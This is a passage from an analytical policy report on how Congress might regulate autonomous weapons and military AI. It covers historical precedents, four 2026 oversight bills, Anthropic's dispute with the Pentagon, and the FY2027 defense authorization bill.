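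**A waiver with notice to Congress** lets an official set aside a limit in an emergency. Without a waiver, a president in a real emergency might break the law. The Pentagon already has to report waivers of its senior reviews. *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists that rule among the NDAA's notable AI provisions.

Notice requirements are also easy to ignore. In 2014 the law required the Pentagon to notify Congress 30 days before transferring detainees out of Guantanamo Bay. The Obama administration exchanged five detainees for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without doing so. It argued that a delay would have endangered Bergdahl's life and that the president had constitutional authority to act. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody faced a penalty.

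Congress can combine several tools in one clause, for example:

*The Department of Defense may not spend money to buy or use a weapon that can select and attack people by itself. In an emergency, the secretary may waive this rule for 60 days and must tell the defense committees within 48 hours. Only a new law can extend the waiver.*

The word "can" makes the clause cover a drone even if the Army has switched off its autonomous mode. The clause leaves out development so that researchers could still build prototypes.

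### Three precedents

**Anti-satellite tests.** In the early 1980s, the Air Force developed a missile that an F-15 pilot could fire at a satellite. In September 1985 a pilot used it to destroy an aging American research satellite. That December, Congress barred money for further tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a similar weapon. The restriction kept the Air Force from shooting at two target satellites it had launched days earlier.

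In 1986, the Air Force fired its anti-satellite missile twice, aiming at stars so engineers could test the seeker without hitting anything. But Congress renewed its ban on testing the missile against objects in space, and the Pentagon canceled the missile in 1988, partly because of rising costs. The ban worked well because the Air Force couldn't fully prove that the weapon worked without a test that other countries could see. The Army could test a drone's autonomous mode inside a hangar or on a closed range, so Congress would need auditors there to enforce a similar ban.

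The Soviet condition is worth copying because it dealt with the worry that only one side would hold back. A similar condition could lift a ban on a type of autonomous drone if an enemy fielded drones of that type. Proving that an enemy had done so would be much harder than detecting a test in space.

In 1992 Congress halted exports of antipersonnel landmines for one year, in a measure from two Democrats, Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans. The next year the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the halt, and Congress kept renewing it. Other countries announced similar halts, and in 1997 many governments signed a treaty banning the mines, but the United States never joined it.

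The export halt was easy to keep because US forces could still use their own mines. Congress tried to go further in 1996 by passing a one-year halt to most American use of these mines, to begin in 1999. The Pentagon objected, and in 1998, before the halt began, Congress let the president waive it. The export halt shows that a temporary ban can last for years if the military doesn't need what it prohibits, but it is poor evidence that a ban would last if the military did need it.

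The defense law for fiscal year 1994 barred research and development that "could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Supporters feared that presidents would be more tempted to use small warheads. Although the five-kiloton limit was clear, the phrase "could lead to" was vague, and the George W. Bush administration complained that it discouraged scientists from legitimate research.

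Congress repealed the ban in 2003 but still required specific approval before engineers could fully develop such a weapon. The Navy deployed a low-yield warhead on submarines in late 2019. A later Congress can always repeal a ban, but this one lasted a decade, and removing it took a public vote in Congress.

### Congress and the commander in chief

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Officials can't spend public money unless Congress has appropriated it. But the president is commander in chief, and defenders of presidential power argue that this role includes deciding how to fight once a war has begun. On their view, Congress could refuse to fund the launcher-hunting drone, but it couldn't tell a general which launchers to attack with it.

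In the best-known cases, the Supreme Court has sided with Congress. In 1799 Congress authorized the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The executive branch told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well, and Captain George Little seized one. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court held him liable for damages because the president's orders couldn't override the statute. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

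Neither case was about choosing weapons during a battle, so the president's lawyers would still have an argument. That argument would be weak against a law on which weapons the military may build, buy or field, because Congress has always made those decisions. It would be stronger against a law on how commanders use a weapon they already have, but Congress has made war crimes illegal under US law, so it clearly has some power over how the military fights.

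Congress probably has its strongest legal authority when it controls money. In 1973 it cut off funds for bombing Cambodia after August 15, and President Nixon stopped the bombing on that date. But a president who objected to a ban could sign the annual defense bill containing it and declare the ban unconstitutional, as presidents of both parties have done with other provisions. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits from individual members of Congress, so they might never rule on the ban itself.

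### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 made the lack of a statute much more obvious. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered incompatible with democratic values, or for fully autonomous weapons. It accepted that the country might eventually need such weapons, but said current AI models weren't reliable enough and offered to help with research to improve them.

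The Pentagon said it had no plans to use the model for either purpose. But it wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and it argued that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. It then took the coercive steps described earlier, including designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon had a point that suppliers shouldn't set the limits on autonomous weapons, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive and another supplier may offer looser terms. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no statute bans these weapons as a class. Anthropic sued in March, but the court would decide whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully, not which weapons the country should have.

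Several senators introduced bills on military AI within about a week in June. Arms Control Today attributes the Senate's sudden interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy.

### Four oversight bills

Some of the 2026 bills would ban particular weapons or uses, but most of their text is about oversight, testing and records. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and Senators Kelly and Schiff have their own bills. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*.

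| Provision | Coons-Reed | Kelly | Schiff | Beyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities in development or being fielded | Autonomous weapons and all Pentagon AI | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting | Any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or AI |
| Human role | Appropriate human judgment, monitoring and a way to deactivate the weapon | "Ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander has final judgment and control | A named person is responsible, and for five years someone must check each target against a second source |
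| Tester | DOT&E oversees tests | DOT&E certifies weapons that can work unsupervised | The Pentagon tests every covered weapon, with DOT&E directing later tests | None named |
| Records | Data on the system after its first operational tests | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions | The same as Kelly, plus the designated commander | Names of those responsible |
| Incident reports | None in the review rules | Central repository, including near misses, with briefings to Congress twice a year | Monitoring for problems that call for new tests or legal review | One report on procedures and any delays they caused |
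| Exemptions | Supervised defenses, mines and some unmonitored weapons | Supervised interceptors | From senior review only: most supervised defenses and some other weapons | Missile defenses and other interceptors |
| Waivers | Updated legal review, during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest" | None | None in the senior review rules | None |

The Coons-Reed bill would require a review before prototyping, earlier than the directive does, and each approval would expire after three years. But it would weaken the reviews by cutting the number of officials who must agree from three to one. The under secretary for research and engineering would decide alone at the first stage and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the second. That under secretary is also responsible for developing new military technology, so the same official would both promote weapons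 and approve them.

The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never does. It creates two levels, based on how much risk a weapon poses to people if it fails. Level 1 means little or no risk, and Level 2 means moderate to high risk. Neither level specifies what a person must do. The launcher-hunting drone would clearly be Level 2, but that wouldn't determine how recent its operator's photographs of the district must be.

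The bill might not cover targeting software at all. It covers AI capabilities but exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon could argue that a program that gives an officer a list of forty targets is exempt because it is not a weapon system.

The most worrying exemption is for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The secretary could exempt such a weapon if a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objected within 30 days. But the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule an executive decision without passing a law. A court might therefore strike down the committees' right to object and leave the exemption in place. The bill's special DOT&E testing rules also wouldn't apply to the weapon, because they exclude exempt systems. Congress could fix this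 by requiring a new law to approve each such weapon.

The provision for waiving legal review also needs revision, because it would let the under secretary "temporarily" waive an updated review "for longer than one year", with no maximum.

Kelly's bill would require certification by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), which is more independent than an office that develops weapons. The requirement would cover any weapon "capable of" selecting and engaging targets without supervision, so the Army couldn't avoid it by switching off a drone's autonomous mode. Testers would play the enemy by jamming and deceiving the weapon, and would test it again after any significant software update. But DOT&E has lost staff, so it might approve weapons too quickly or hold up good ones for months.

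Kelly's incident repository is probably the most useful provision in any of the four bills. It would include cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but nobody fired. Airlines learn a lot from near misses because near misses are far more common than crashes, and the bill would require the Pentagon to copy aviation's reporting systems. Operators could also report unreliable weapons or confusing displays "without fear of reprisal".

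The design rules are weaker. They apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only when appropriate for the weapon's design.

Under Schiff's bill, a semi-autonomous weapon could skip senior review only if it had no capability to work autonomously. This is a better test than the directive's, which depends on what the military intends. But the bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Many semi-autonomous weapons identify possible targets for an operator, so the word "or" could classify them as autonomous and overwhelm the senior reviews. Replacing "or" with "and" would mostly solve the problem.

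The bill would also hold a designated commander accountable for every engagement or class of engagements. This is a sensible way to keep someone responsible, but the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the weapon's chain of command. Read literally, this definition could make one general accountable for thousands of drone strikes without time to examine any of them. The officer who approves the launch would usually be a better choice.

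Beyer's bill would, for five years, require a commander or operator to verify every target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Nobody can do this for a drone that finds its target after launch and has no radio link. The bill might therefore, in effect, temporarily ban many autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could try to avoid the ban by arguing that it had verified the type of target in advance.

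For targeting software, the value of a secondary source depends on its age. A ten-year-old photograph of a naval compound isn't generated by AI, but it won't show a school built there since. The bill's wording might also allow a second AI program as the secondary source. The bill should require recent information from an independent source.

Beyer's bill has no testing rules. It would require a single report to Congress, covering the new procedures and whether they had prevented or delayed the use of force. The bill should also require the report to include how many bad targets the checks had caught, so that Congress could weigh the rule's benefits against its drawbacks.

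### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

Most of these ideas have little chance of passing as separate bills. They have a better chance as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on June 4, after heated debates about the Iran war and other matters (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own on June 10 by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense). The full House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

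The two versions treated autonomous weapons quite differently. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's text mostly followed Coons and Reed but added large parts of Kelly's bill, including the incident repository and records of how weapons select targets. It also included a proposal from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Troops may need those skills to take over when a drone's software fails.

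The House Armed Services Committee mainly told the Pentagon to update its own policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the update would cover AI that helps with planning, choosing targets, matching weapons to them or recommending attacks. The House text was therefore vaguer than the Senate's about what the Pentagon must do, but clearer about including software that only recommends targets. It also had a section on reporting AI incidents.

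Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, and Reed, its senior Democrat, released a negotiated text on December 8 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The House released its own version that day, and the two still differed (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The bill had not passed then, and the House draft left its bill number blank.

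It is not yet established which of the main autonomous-weapons provisions survived. The Senate committee's announcement doesn't mention them. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) confirms only some related sections:

- Section 113 sets standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.
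- Section 212 concerns DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which the office had removed from its website.
- Section 226 sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats.
- Section 241 requires a plan and report on reconnaissance units built around drones.

These sections are in the parts of the bill on buying and developing equipment. The House committee had put its rules on AI incidents and autonomy policy much later, in sections 1501 and 1513, so their absence from the earlier parts doesn't mean that negotiators dropped them. The four headings also don't show whether negotiators kept the provisions on human judgment, certification or the incident repository.

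### Objections from both sides

The Pentagon mainly objects that tighter rules would slow it down while China and other rivals kept going. This objection is strongest against Kelly's retesting rule. Manufacturers in Ukraine sometimes change a drone's software within days of the enemy finding a new way to jam it, and a months-long test would make that impossible. The compromise suggested for the AWARE Act, which would require full tests only after major changes, would help here too.

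Smaller manufacturers could also object that, unlike large contractors, they can't afford to wait a year for certification. Shared government test ranges would help. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, has defended the weapons themselves, arguing that there is no moral high ground in using a landmine that can't distinguish a school bus from a tank. He is right that a smarter weapon can be safer than a crude one, but someone still has to test whether it can make that distinction.

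Other critics think Congress is encouraging the Pentagon too much. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for robust safeguards in the defense bill. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's text largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a summary of its bill, also lists autonomous systems among the technologies the bill would accelerate.

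The critics are mostly right about the Senate text's direction, but it would place one important limit on the Pentagon. Hegseth could no longer rewrite the human-judgment standard by himself, because Congress would have to change the law. Field reads both chambers' bills partly as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

Coons and Reed's wording could be stricter than the directive because it requires "continuous and rigorous human oversight" and a way for people to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can continuously oversee or deactivate the launcher-hunting drone after launch, so it would seem to fail both requirements. But the Pentagon could ask for the exemption for unmonitored weapons, and the policy of maximizing autonomy would give it a reason to do so.
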